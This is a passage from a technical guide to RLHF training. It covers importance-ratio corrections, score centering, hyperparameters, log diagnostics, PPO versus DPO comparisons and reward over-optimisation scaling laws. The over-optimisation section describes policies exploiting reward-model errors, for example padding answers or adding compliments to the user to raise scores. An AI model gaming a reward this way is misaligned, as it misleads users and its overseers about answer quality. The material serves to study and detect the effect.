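The reasoning is that the reward applies to the whole completion, so the correction should too. Averaging also makes GSPO less sensitive to erratic ratios at single tokens. Its limits have to be very narrow, and Lambert lists 0.9997 and 1.0004 as the defaults. For a completion of 1,000 tokens, this allows the probability of the whole text to fall by 26% or rise by 49%. When a completion passes the limit, all its tokens drop out of the update. If one token's ratio were 3 and the other 999 were exactly 1, the completion's ratio would be 1.0011, which is above the upper limit. With a positive advantage, GSPO would then drop the whole completion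 from the update, while PPO would drop only the one token.

Lambert says both methods came from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models, where token ratios are least stable, and considers them less useful in smaller academic experiments. An RLHF run on a dense model with answers of a few hundred tokens may not have the problem they solve.

### Limiting changes in probability instead of ratios

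*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that the ratio is the wrong measure of a change in the policy, and that PPO therefore restrains rare tokens too much and common ones too little. A token that goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 10, which is outside PPO's range, but the policy behaves almost as before. If a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio of 0.81 is within the range, yet the chance of some other token appearing has risen from 1% to 20%.

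DPPO approximates the divergence between the old and new policies at each token and drops tokens where it exceeds a limit. The simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, |π − π_old|, with a limit of δ.

The table compares the methods on two tokens with an advantage of +1, using the default limits Lambert lists. Each entry is the factor that multiplies A × ∇log π.

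| Method | From 0.01 to 0.03 (ratio 3) | From 0.50 to 0.75 (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped importance sampling | 3 | 1.5 |
| PPO (limit 1.2) or DAPO (limit 1.28) | 0 | 0 |
| TIS or CISPO (cap 2) | 2 | 1.5 |
| IcePop (range 0.5 to 5) | 3 | 1.5 |
| DPPO (δ = 0.2) | 3 | 0 |

At δ = 0.2, DPPO addresses only half of the criticism. It loosens the limit on rare tokens but doesn't tighten it on common ones. A probability that changes by at most 20% can't change by more than 0.2 in absolute terms, so any token within PPO's range is also within DPPO's. The token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 changed by 0.19, so DPPO would also let it fall further. Restraining common tokens more than PPO does would require a smaller δ.

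Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trained more efficiently and stably than GRPO baselines, even without a technique that makes the trainer send each token through the same parts of a mixture-of-experts model as the sampler did. Marek and Ryabinin got less favourable results when they added random noise to the sampler's weights. DPPO runs collapsed after roughly 160, 80 and 20 steps at three increasing levels of noise. Limiting movement evidently doesn't protect against every kind of mismatch.

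DPPO shares PPO's weakness that once a token's probability moves past the limit, no gradient brings it back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* keeps the boundary at |π − π_old| = δ but replaces the abrupt cut-off with a smooth penalty that pulls the probability back once it has crossed.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin asked why reinforcement learning can collapse because of rounding differences between two copies of the same model, when supervised fine-tuning works well even on text from a completely different model. They trace this difference to the identity that keeps baselines from biasing the gradient. The average of ∇log π is zero only when the samples come from π itself.

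Suppose the trainer gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, but because of a numerical bias the sampler gives "yes" 0.6. The only weight is the difference between their logits, so the score is 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". Its average over the sampler's answers is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.1

If both answers earn a reward of 1, neither should become more likely, but the average update still raises the probability of "yes". Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. It moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's. If the sampler stayed fixed, the drift would stop once the two matched, as in supervised learning. But the sampler then receives the trainer's new weights, and the same numerical bias again raises its probability of "yes" above the trainer's. Over many updates, the policy's probability of "yes" can approach 1, although "no" earns the same reward.

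In general, the expected update at a given point in a text has two parts:

E[R × score] = E[R] × E[score] + covariance of R and score

All averages are over the sampler's choices. The covariance contains the information about which tokens led to higher rewards. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces the other term, the drift, but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage varies within a completion. For example, the expected advantage is negative after a mistake in a calculation, and the drift then pushes the trainer away from the sampler.

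Score centering subtracts the average score from each token's score. In the example, the scores become 0.4 and −0.6, and their average under the sampler is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Uncapped importance sampling also removes the drift, but with more noise. Capping the ratios brings some of the drift back. A perfect value function would also remove the drift, because it would make the expected advantage zero at every token.

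The average score depends on the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Marek and Ryabinin estimate that storing these for a batch of 1,024 completions of 32,000 tokens each would take 20 terabytes. They store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the full set sums to 1. In their tests, this worked as well as the full calculation and added less than 1% to the running time.

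They tested the method by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics while making the sampler's number formats progressively less precise. The cache in the table stores the sampler's intermediate results for the text so far.

| Sampler | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| With a 4-bit cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
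| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The percentages are accuracy during training. In the last row, every method other than TIS and score centering ended below 5%.

The methods ranked differently when the sampler used stale weights. In a test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best in combination with TIS or masking. PPO and DAPO also avoided collapse in this test, but they collapsed under coarse number formats and weight noise. Their clipping suits ratios that arise because the policy has moved, but numerical errors produce large ratios even when it hasn't.

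Marek and Ryabinin chose severe mismatches and short texts so that differences would appear within a few hundred steps. They argue that milder mismatches cause the same trouble in longer runs because drift accumulates. This is plausible, but they didn't test it in long runs, and correction made no difference at their mildest setting. They cite one team that found 8-bit sampling stable with importance sampling alone, and another, at Microsoft, whose runs diverged despite 16-bit sampling and efforts to minimise the mismatch. Lambert writes that many leading laboratories reportedly use score centering, and *s³* combines it with IcePop.

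All of Marek and Ryabinin's tasks had checkable answers. The algebra of drift doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so score centering should remove drift with a reward model too. A run that used raw reward-model scores would drift more, since the arbitrary level of the scores would multiply the drift. It is less certain that the correction would produce better answers. Typical RLHF answers are short, which leaves less time for versions of the policy to diverge. On the other hand, when a program checks the answers, collapse quickly shows up as falling accuracy, whereas a reward model might keep giving high scores to text that has drifted.

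Score centering and token ratios also leave one error from stale data uncorrected. A token's advantage depends on how the rest of the answer usually goes. If the old policy often made arithmetic errors after choosing a certain method, that method has a low advantage, even if the current policy would get the arithmetic right. The error grows as the current policy moves away from the old one.

*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a KL penalty between the trainer and the sampler at every token. The sampler regularly receives new weights, so this penalty, like TRPO's limit, applies only to recent movement. Combined with TIS, the method came first on all six of the paper's agent tasks, which included online shopping, games and software engineering. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, it scored 14.3% higher than score centering with or without TIS. On the game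 BabyAI, it scored 9.9 times as high as the best alternative, a combination of importance sampling and PPO's clipping. In tasks like these, one different action changes everything the agent sees afterwards, so old advantages go out of date quickly. The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary RLHF, where each episode is one answer to one prompt and the policy has less opportunity to diverge in this way.

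## Running an iteration and choosing the settings

Each iteration samples responses to one batch of prompts and uses them to update the policy. The version below uses RLOO advantages and PPO's clipping, and subtracts the KL penalty from the reward.

1. Load the policy, the reference model and the reward model.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample k completions for each.
3. Score every completion, and give a fixed low score to any that has no end token.
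4. Compute the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under the policy and under the reference model.
5. Subtract the penalty from each score and turn the results into advantages.
6. Take one or more gradient steps.
7. Log the results, copy the new weights to the sampler, and return to step 2.

```
policy    = load(supervised_model)
reference = freeze(copy(policy))
reward    = freeze(load(reward_model))

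for x in batches(prompts):
    y     = sample(policy, x, k, temperature)
    score = reward(x, y)
    score[y has no end token] = penalty
    old   = logprobs(policy, x, y)             # one number per token
    ref   = logprobs(reference, x, y)
    R     = score - beta * sum(old - ref)      # one number per completion
    A     = (R - mean(R for same prompt)) * k / (k - 1)
    for m in minibatches(x, y, old, A):
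        ratio = exp(logprobs(policy, m) - m.old)
        gain  = min(ratio * m.A, clip(ratio, 1 - eps, 1 + eps) * m.A)
        step(policy, loss = -sum(gain) / (length_limit * size(m)))
    log(score, old - ref, ratio, entropy, length)
```

Step 5 changes in PPO with a value function because each token has its own penalty and advantage. The loss also includes the value function's squared error, often with a weight of 0.1.

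When a model reasons before answering, developers must also choose which part of its output the reward model scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of open NVIDIA models, describes an RLHF stage in which the reward model scores only the final answer. If the reasoning never ends, the reward model scores the whole unfinished text, usually low because its training data contained nothing similar.

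### Memory and time

The models being trained take up most of the memory. With 16-bit weights and the Adam optimiser, a common setup stores 16 bytes for each trained parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for Adam's two running averages. A frozen model needs only two bytes per parameter. If every model has 7 billion parameters, the policy takes 112 GB and the reference and reward models take 14 GB each, for a total of 140 GB. Training a value function of the same size adds another 112 GB, which raises the total to 252 GB. Intermediate results and the sampler's own copy of the weights need additional memory.

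Huang and colleagues trained on machines with eight H100 processors, which usually have 80 GB of memory each. For their 6.9-billion-parameter policy, they still moved the reference and reward models to ordinary computer memory. The models don't all have to be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value function even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because larger reward models were less stable to train.

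Generating answers takes most of the training time. A 500-token answer needs about 500 passes through the network to generate, but only one to score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that generation took more than 95% of their training time. Hardware can generate many answers at once with little extra delay, so they tried larger batches while keeping the number of gradient steps the same. The score in the table is an average over 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill.

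| Prompts per batch | Completions per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The larger batches were faster but slightly worse, because the policy took several steps on each batch and the later steps used stale completions. These runs were very unstable at first because the value function's predictions went out of date within a batch. Ivison and colleagues fixed the instability by recomputing the predictions and the old log-probabilities just before each step. This resets every probability ratio to 1, so the update treats stale completions as fresh and clipping has no effect.

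Scoring can also take a lot of compute. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model is a 235-billion-parameter language model that reasons in writing about two completions before rating them. It compares every pair of the 16 completions for a prompt, 120 in all. With 128 prompts per batch, each gradient step requires 15,360 written comparisons.

### One prompt with two completions

Suppose the reward model gives two completions of one prompt scores of 1.8 and 0.6. Their log ratios to the reference model are 4.0 and 1.0 nats, so the policy is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to write the first completion, and 2.7 times as likely to write the second. With β = 0.05, the penalised rewards are

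1.8 − 0.05 × 4.0 = 1.60
0.6 − 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.55

With two completions, each one's baseline is the other's reward, so the advantages are +1.05 and −1.05.

| β | First reward | Second reward | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.60 | +1.20, −1.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.55 | +1.05, −1.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.30, +0.30 |

At β = 0.4 the two rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt. Above 0.4, the update favours the completion that the reward model scored lower.

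The formula for the best policy under the penalty explains the turning point. At the optimum, the log ratios of two completions differ by their difference in score divided by β. At β = 0.4, that is 1.2/0.4 = 3 nats, which is exactly the current difference between 4.0 and 1.0. At β = 0.05, it is 1.2/0.05 = 24 nats, so the run will almost certainly end before the policy reaches the optimum.

If the penalty were part of the reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove β's gradual effect on the advantages. With two completions, the advantages would be +1 and −1 for every β below 0.4, even at 0.39, where the rewards differ by only 0.03. Just above 0.4, they would switch to −1 and +1.

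### Published settings

The table compares six sets of runs that used a learned reward. Batch sizes are in completions, and the totals for the two Nemotron models are calculated from their reported batch sizes and step counts.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues | *Nemotron-Cascade* | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
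| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | PPO | PPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Policy parameters | 774 million | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | 13 billion | 8 and 14 billion | 30 billion, 3 billion active |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ (style), 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ (summaries) | Final value not stated | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 1,024 (style), 512 (summaries) | 512 | 512 | 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
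| Completions per prompt | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| β | 0.1 (news), 0.03 (Reddit), adaptive (style) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a larger reward model | 0 | 0.03 |
| ε | "Default", no number | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No effect | No effect |
| γ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Not used | Not used |
| λ | "Default", no number | Not stated | 0.95 | 0.95 | Not used | Not used |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
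| Episodes | 2 million | 256,000 | 1 million | About 61,000 | About 820,000 | About 61,000 |
| Temperature | 0.7, or 0.5 for news | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |

*Tulu 3* (2024) isn't in the table because its final models used PPO only on tasks with checkable answers. Those runs set β to 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.07 for the 70-billion-parameter model, both within the range that others have used with reward models.

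The learning rates differ by a factor of 14, but the number of gradient steps differs far more. Ziegler and colleagues took about 15,600 steps for summaries, Ouyang and colleagues 4,000, Ivison and colleagues about 950, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* about 30. Huang and colleagues used the same peak learning rate as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* but took some 7,800 steps, so their policy could move much further. The *Nemotron-Cascade 2* run also had a head start, because an earlier stage had trained the policy to imitate a model that had been through RLHF. A developer who copies a learning rate should also check how many steps the original run took and what training its starting model had already received.

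Some published settings have no effect on the run they describe. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) lists a clipping range of 0.272 and the k2 estimator for a GRPO run, but β is zero, so the estimator has no effect. The run's 24 processors each handle eight completions per step, so they process the whole batch of 192 in one step. Unless the code makes further passes over the batch, the clipping range has no effect either.

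When the sampling temperature is below 1, the trainer must compute probabilities at that same temperature. If two tokens' raw numbers differ by 1, a sampler at 0.7 draws the likelier one 81% of the time, but a trainer working at 1 would compute 73%. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this mismatch by building the temperature into the model before training began. *Nemotron-Cascade* also sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each position, together about 5% of the probability. Unless the trainer excludes the same tokens, its probabilities won't quite match the sampler's.

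Only Ouyang and colleagues, among those in the table, report wide searches over several settings. They tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on their two smaller policies. Runs without the extra term that keeps training on ordinary text all diverged at learning rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶. People rated the results of a batch size of 512 highest among sizes from 64 to 1,024. Minibatches of 32 did slightly better than 64, but the final models used 64 because it used more of the hardware's capacity. Training beyond 256,000 episodes didn't help.

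For a new run on a model of 7 to 14 billion parameters, a learning rate of 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶, one gradient step per batch and a temperature of 1 are sensible starting points. With RLOO or GRPO, 4 to 16 completions per prompt is reasonable. A β of 0.03 to 0.05 suits reward models whose scores have a standard deviation of about 1 to 2, like Huang and colleagues' models. If the standard deviation is twice as large, β should double.

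### Implementation details

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details but ran a direct comparison for only one, reward whitening. They support the others with reasoning, earlier studies, or the fact that OpenAI had done the same.

Dropout has to be off because it randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the same text gets a different log-probability on every pass. This makes the KL estimate unreliable and makes PPO's ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed. Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy without dropout.

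The value function starts as a copy of the reward model, which should give better early updates than starting with a random output layer. But the reward model's outputs before the end token are mostly negative, so the copy might predict −5 partway through a summary that finally scores 0.65. At λ = 1, a token at that point would get an advantage of 5.65, although the summary may be no better than average.

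Advantage whitening removes most of this common error because, unlike reward whitening, it doesn't add the batch average back. It also makes the size of the update independent of the scale of the scores, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. This probably explains why Ivison and colleagues could leave their rewards unnormalised and still find PPO robust to differences in range. They compared their program with four other open PPO implementations. All five whiten advantages, but only two start the value function from the reward model, and only theirs gives cut-off completions a fixed low score.

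Huang and colleagues found that models trained with and without reward whitening did about equally well when their summaries were of similar length. The lower preference rate with whitening therefore seems to come mainly from its shorter summaries. A developer who tests such a change on average preference alone could mistake a difference in length for a difference in quality.

Fixed penalties can also distort the other advantages in a group. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives answers that mix languages the lowest score in the batch minus 10. If one of eight completions is penalised this way and the other seven score within a point or two of each other, GRPO gives the penalised one an advantage of about −2.6 and each of the others roughly +0.4, so the differences among the seven nearly disappear. Ivison and colleagues' score of −10 for cut-off completions would have the same effect under GRPO. A milder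 penalty, or leaving the penalised completion out when computing the mean and standard deviation, would preserve more of the differences among the other completions.

### Reading the logs

The first batch is a useful test of the code. Before the first gradient step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio should be zero and every probability ratio 1. Very small deviations can come from rounding, but larger ones point to an error, such as active dropout, different temperatures or misaligned filler tokens.

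After that, six quantities show how the run is going.

- **Reward.** The log should show the reward model's score and the penalised reward separately, because a rising score can hide a growing penalty.
- **KL divergence.** It normally rises from zero. Dividing it by the average length makes runs with different answer lengths comparable.
- **Clip fraction.** This is the share of tokens whose probability ratio has left the clipping range. With one gradient step per batch it should stay at zero.
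- **Entropy.** A gradual fall is normal, but a steep early one is a warning sign.
- **Length.** The average should appear next to the share of completions that reach the length limit.
- **Value error.** Dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the returns makes it easier to read. A result of 0.25 means the value function explains three quarters of the variation. Above 1, predicting the average every time would do better.

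In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter policies, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so this was at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, yet both runs ended with higher penalised rewards than the others. The reward curve alone would have made them look like the best runs, but their summaries ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

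| What the log shows | What to change first |
|---|---|
| KL divergence jumps and the score swings or falls | Lower the learning rate, then take fewer steps per batch |
| Clip fraction climbs within each batch | Take fewer steps per batch |
| Score stays flat and KL stays near zero | Raise the learning rate |
| Score stays flat after KL has risen | Lower β if the penalties differ between completions as much as the scores do |
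| Score and KL keep rising while samples get worse | Stop earlier or raise β |
| Entropy falls steeply | Lower the learning rate, then add an entropy bonus |
| Length grows towards the limit | Check the end token and how the loss averages over tokens, then adjust the reward for length |
| Value error stays high | Start the value function from the reward model, then raise its learning rate |
| Training collapses at a modest learning rate | Remove prompts unlike those the reward model trained on |
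| Scores on unrelated tests fall | Mix in ordinary text during training |

Most of these pairings follow from how the update works, and few have direct experimental support. The advice on learning rates is consistent with the runs that diverged in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments. Ivison and colleagues found that several passes over each batch destabilised PPO, and that repeating the whole set of prompts brought no gain and sometimes made training collapse. Ouyang and colleagues took eight steps per batch without such trouble, but they used each completion in only one of those steps.

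The choice of prompts can have a large effect on the result. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so its developers used prompts from the reward model's own training data. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts lowered the score on a mathematics test by 2%. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to a run on Llama 3, the model's average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the 61.3 it had before PPO. The same change lowered the average of a model based on Llama 2 by only 0.4 points. New prompts can also help if the reward model can judge the answers. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the Llama 2 model's accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%.

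Ouyang and colleagues found that raising β didn't fix the loss of abilities. They raised it to 2, a hundred times the usual value, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, and its reward dropped sharply. Training on ordinary text alongside the reinforcement learning fixed most of the damage but doubled the training time.

An increase in answer length is hard to interpret because longer answers may really be better. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adjusts its rewards for length and gives short answers a bonus only if they are also good. The earlier *Nemotron-Cascade* relied on a 12,000-token limit to control length, since answers that reached it scored badly.

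### The gain from PPO over DPO

A developer with preference pairs could skip the loop and use DPO, which trains on the pairs directly. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. Before training with either method, the model's average score was 56.8.

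| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Its largest advantages were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The safety advantage comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO lowered safety scores less than DPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on safety.

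The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Unlike DPO, PPO can learn from a reward model larger than the policy. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO reached 62.8. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8.

These gains were expensive. PPO on UltraFeedback took three days, after ten hours of training the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

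*Tulu 3*, released later in 2024, found no advantage for PPO, which scored slightly below DPO in a setup the developers hadn't tuned. PPO ran for about 28 hours on two machines and DPO for about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. The developers thought more tuning might have raised PPO's score, but they used DPO to train on preferences and kept PPO for tasks with checkable answers. Together, the two comparisons suggest that PPO's advantage on fixed preference data is about a point at best and depends on careful tuning and a good reward model.

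DPO implies a reward for each answer, and Huang and colleagues tested how often this reward ranked new pairs of answers the same way people had. At all three model sizes, it agreed with people less often than a separate reward model trained on the same preference data, which may help explain any advantage PPO has over DPO. PPO also learns from the policy's current completions, whereas DPO learns only from the answers in the dataset.

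RLHF produces larger gains in more recent recipes, but those gains are relative to the model before RLHF, not to DPO. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF raised an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, where another language model judges the answers. The model's score on a coding test rose from 56.7 to 67.3, although the RLHF prompts included no competitive programming. Its score fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a word limit. The developers attribute the drop to overlap between the two sets of prompts and a reward model whose preferences conflicted with strict instructions. A later training stage with checkable instructions more than recovered the loss in a version of the model that can also answer without reasoning.

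*Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares RLHF with on-policy distillation, in which the policy generates text and a teacher model's probabilities supply an advantage for each token. On the harder prompts of a newer version of ArenaHard, 160 steps of RLHF raised the score from 71.5 to 80.7, while 52 steps of distillation raised it to 85.5. On creative writing, the two methods ended almost level, at 71.2 and 71.0. But the step count for distillation leaves out the training of the teachers, one of which was trained with RLHF.

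## Telling real improvement from a higher score

An RLHF run nearly always raises the reward model's score, because every update pushes the policy towards completions that score well. A rising score shows that the optimisation is working, but the answers may not have improved. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Detecting this requires judging the answers by a measure that wasn't used in training.

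### Why training finds the reward model's errors

Choosing answers by their reward-model score selects both for good answers and for answers that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the scores have a variance of 1.25. Answers that score 3 points above average are then, on average, only 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4 points better in quality, and the other 0.6 points are error.

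Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this regressional Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. These errors make the score overstate quality, but they don't make the answers worse. In the example, quality still rises by 0.8 points for every point of score.

Quality can fall while the score rises only if the relation between the two changes as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen mainly on text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to give points for length. The policy then writes longer answers, and the score keeps rising even after the extra text stops helping the reader. Length may also never have been what made the answers better. Informative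 answers tend to be long, so padding a short answer can raise its score without adding information.

Reinforcement learning also selects answers repeatedly. For example, one answer in a hundred might end with a compliment to the user, which raises the score by half a point without improving the answer. Because the extra half point always comes with similar wording, the update makes that wording more probable. The next batch then contains more compliments, and the next update reinforces them again.

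### The curves of 2022

Measuring this effect with people would have taken a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of these smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

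They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. The KL divergence between the kept answers and ordinary samples is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

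Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score then followed

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality improves at the start, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

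The second formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. If u is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, then the gain divided by the largest gain is u × (1 − log u) for any a and b. For best-of-n, it is u × (2 − u).

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the largest gain, reinforcement learning | Share of the largest gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% | 75% |
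| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | −195% |

By these formulas, a reinforcement learning run that stops at half or twice the ideal divergence keeps more than 90% of the possible gain. At 7.4 times the ideal divergence, the policy is back to its original quality, and beyond that it is worse. Best-of-n declines faster, but it usually doesn't get that far because each additional nat of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

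With larger reward models, the gain peaked later and at a higher value. In the reinforcement learning runs, the fits used the same a for reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as the models grew. Even a modest fall in b can move the peak a long way, because the peak's location depends on b exponentially. With a = 1, for instance, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the largest gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

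More comparisons also helped, although the constants didn't follow a clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

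Divergence was a poor way to compare methods. PPO diverged much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one doesn't suit the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

The gold model makes the measurement precise, but whatever it prefers counts as quality, so the experiment can't detect labellers who choose answers that merely look good. The small reward models also had the same architecture as the gold model. If they shared some of its mistakes, over-optimisation against real people would be worse than these curves suggest.

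### Human judges and later tests

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall in 2020 with human judges. They trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL penalties so that some policies moved much further than others, one of them to a divergence of 250 nats. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions and the labellers' preferences were anti-correlated.

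The same effect appeared with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Picking summaries by ROUGE made quality peak sooner and at a much lower level than picking them by a reward model. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained on feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on that model's summaries.

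Later work shows the same effect in methods other than PPO. DPO and similar methods train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning describes them too. The paper measures quality as the share of comparisons that a model's answers win, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

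Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply two things that were missing in 2022: a reason for the square root, and a rule for the amount of data. The first comes from an inequality that holds for any policy and any positive number t:

t × E[r] under the policy ≤ KL + log E[e^(t × r)] under the reference model

Let r be the true quality, measured from the reference model's average and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The last term is then t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

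gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 × KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 × KL). Quadrupling the divergence therefore doubles the upper bound on the gain.

The preference data set a second limit. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and, in this simplified model, contains no information about any others. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. This leads to

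gain ≤ σ√(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The lower of the two limits applies. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, they meet at about 12 nats, and moving further can't raise the ceiling. More data raise it very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts it by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they recorded the largest gain from best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. With the two larger reward models and noise-free labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than the alternatives.

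They tested best-of-n and a calculated version of the ideal policy π*, but they didn't train a policy or collect human judgements. Since PPO uses divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n, a developer shouldn't treat the 12 nats as a stopping point for PPO. The result supports keeping a policy closer to its starting model when the reward model was trained on little data.

### When the loop optimised what was scored

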